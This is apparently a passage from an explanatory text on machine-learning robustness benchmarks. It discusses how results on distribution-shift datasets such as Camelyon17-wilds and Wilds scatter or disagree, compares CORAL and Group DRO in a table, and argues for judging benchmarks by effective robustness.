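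On the tumour images of Camelyon17-wilds, accuracy at a new hospital had no linear relationship to accuracy at the source hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy at the source hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new one, so a drop measured on one model means very little. Part of the scatter may arise because many of the images come from the same slide and are therefore similar. In an experiment with CIFAR-10, filling the test set with altered copies of a few images made the results scatter much more.

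A close fit to a line relating source and target scores can also be a bad sign. Suppose a benchmark is meant to penalise models that recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Relying on the hospital raises a model's score on the source and lowers it on the target, so models that rely on it to different degrees should stray from a rising line. If hundreds of models all fall on the line, either they rely on the shortcut equally or the shortcut still works on the target. Either way, the results don't show that the benchmark can identify a model that avoids the shortcut.

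*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that standard benchmarks for generalising to new kinds of data do not separate the kinds of data well. CLIP did well on these benchmarks without training on them, possibly because it had already seen similar images. The paper proposes a harder test in which both the look of the images and the classes change. This test leaves more room for improvement, but makes a drop in performance harder to attribute to one cause.

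### Benchmarks of the same shift that disagree

If two benchmarks measure robustness to the same thing, methods that do well on one should do well on the other. Bell and colleagues (2024) tested 22 methods on eight benchmarks of spurious correlations, which are links between a label and an irrelevant feature such as an image's background, and found that the methods ranked differently from one benchmark to another.

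*Wilds* contains similar conflicts. CORAL is a training method that makes features similar across sources, and Group DRO concentrates on the group with the largest error:

| Dataset and score | Standard training | CORAL | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, new cameras (F1) | 31.0 | 32.8 | 23.9 |
| Tumours, new hospital (accuracy) | 70.3 | 59.5 | 68.4 |
| Online comments, worst demographic group (accuracy) | 56.0 | 65.6 | 70.0 |
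| Product reviews, 10th percentile of users (accuracy) | 53.8 | 52.9 | 53.3 |

The last two rows both show how well a model works for the people it serves worst. Group DRO gained 14 points on the first and lost half a point on the second. The tumour scores varied by 6 to 8 points between training runs, so the differences in the tumour row are less reliable.

If two benchmarks of background shift rank methods differently, a result on one of them can't show "robustness to backgrounds" in general. The disagreement doesn't prove that either benchmark has an artefact, because backgrounds can mislead a model in many ways and a method may handle one but not another. A builder should name a benchmark after what the data contain, such as "satellite images from before 2013 and after 2015", and use the broader name only if other benchmarks of the same variation rank methods similarly.

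That comparison should use effective robustness. Better models tend to score higher on almost every test set, so raw accuracies on two benchmarks can be correlated even when the benchmarks have nothing else in common. In *Measuring Robustness*, models with higher accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images also had higher accuracy on corrupted images and on ImageNet-V2, but their effective robustness on corrupted images was only weakly correlated with their effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 (*r* = 0.24).
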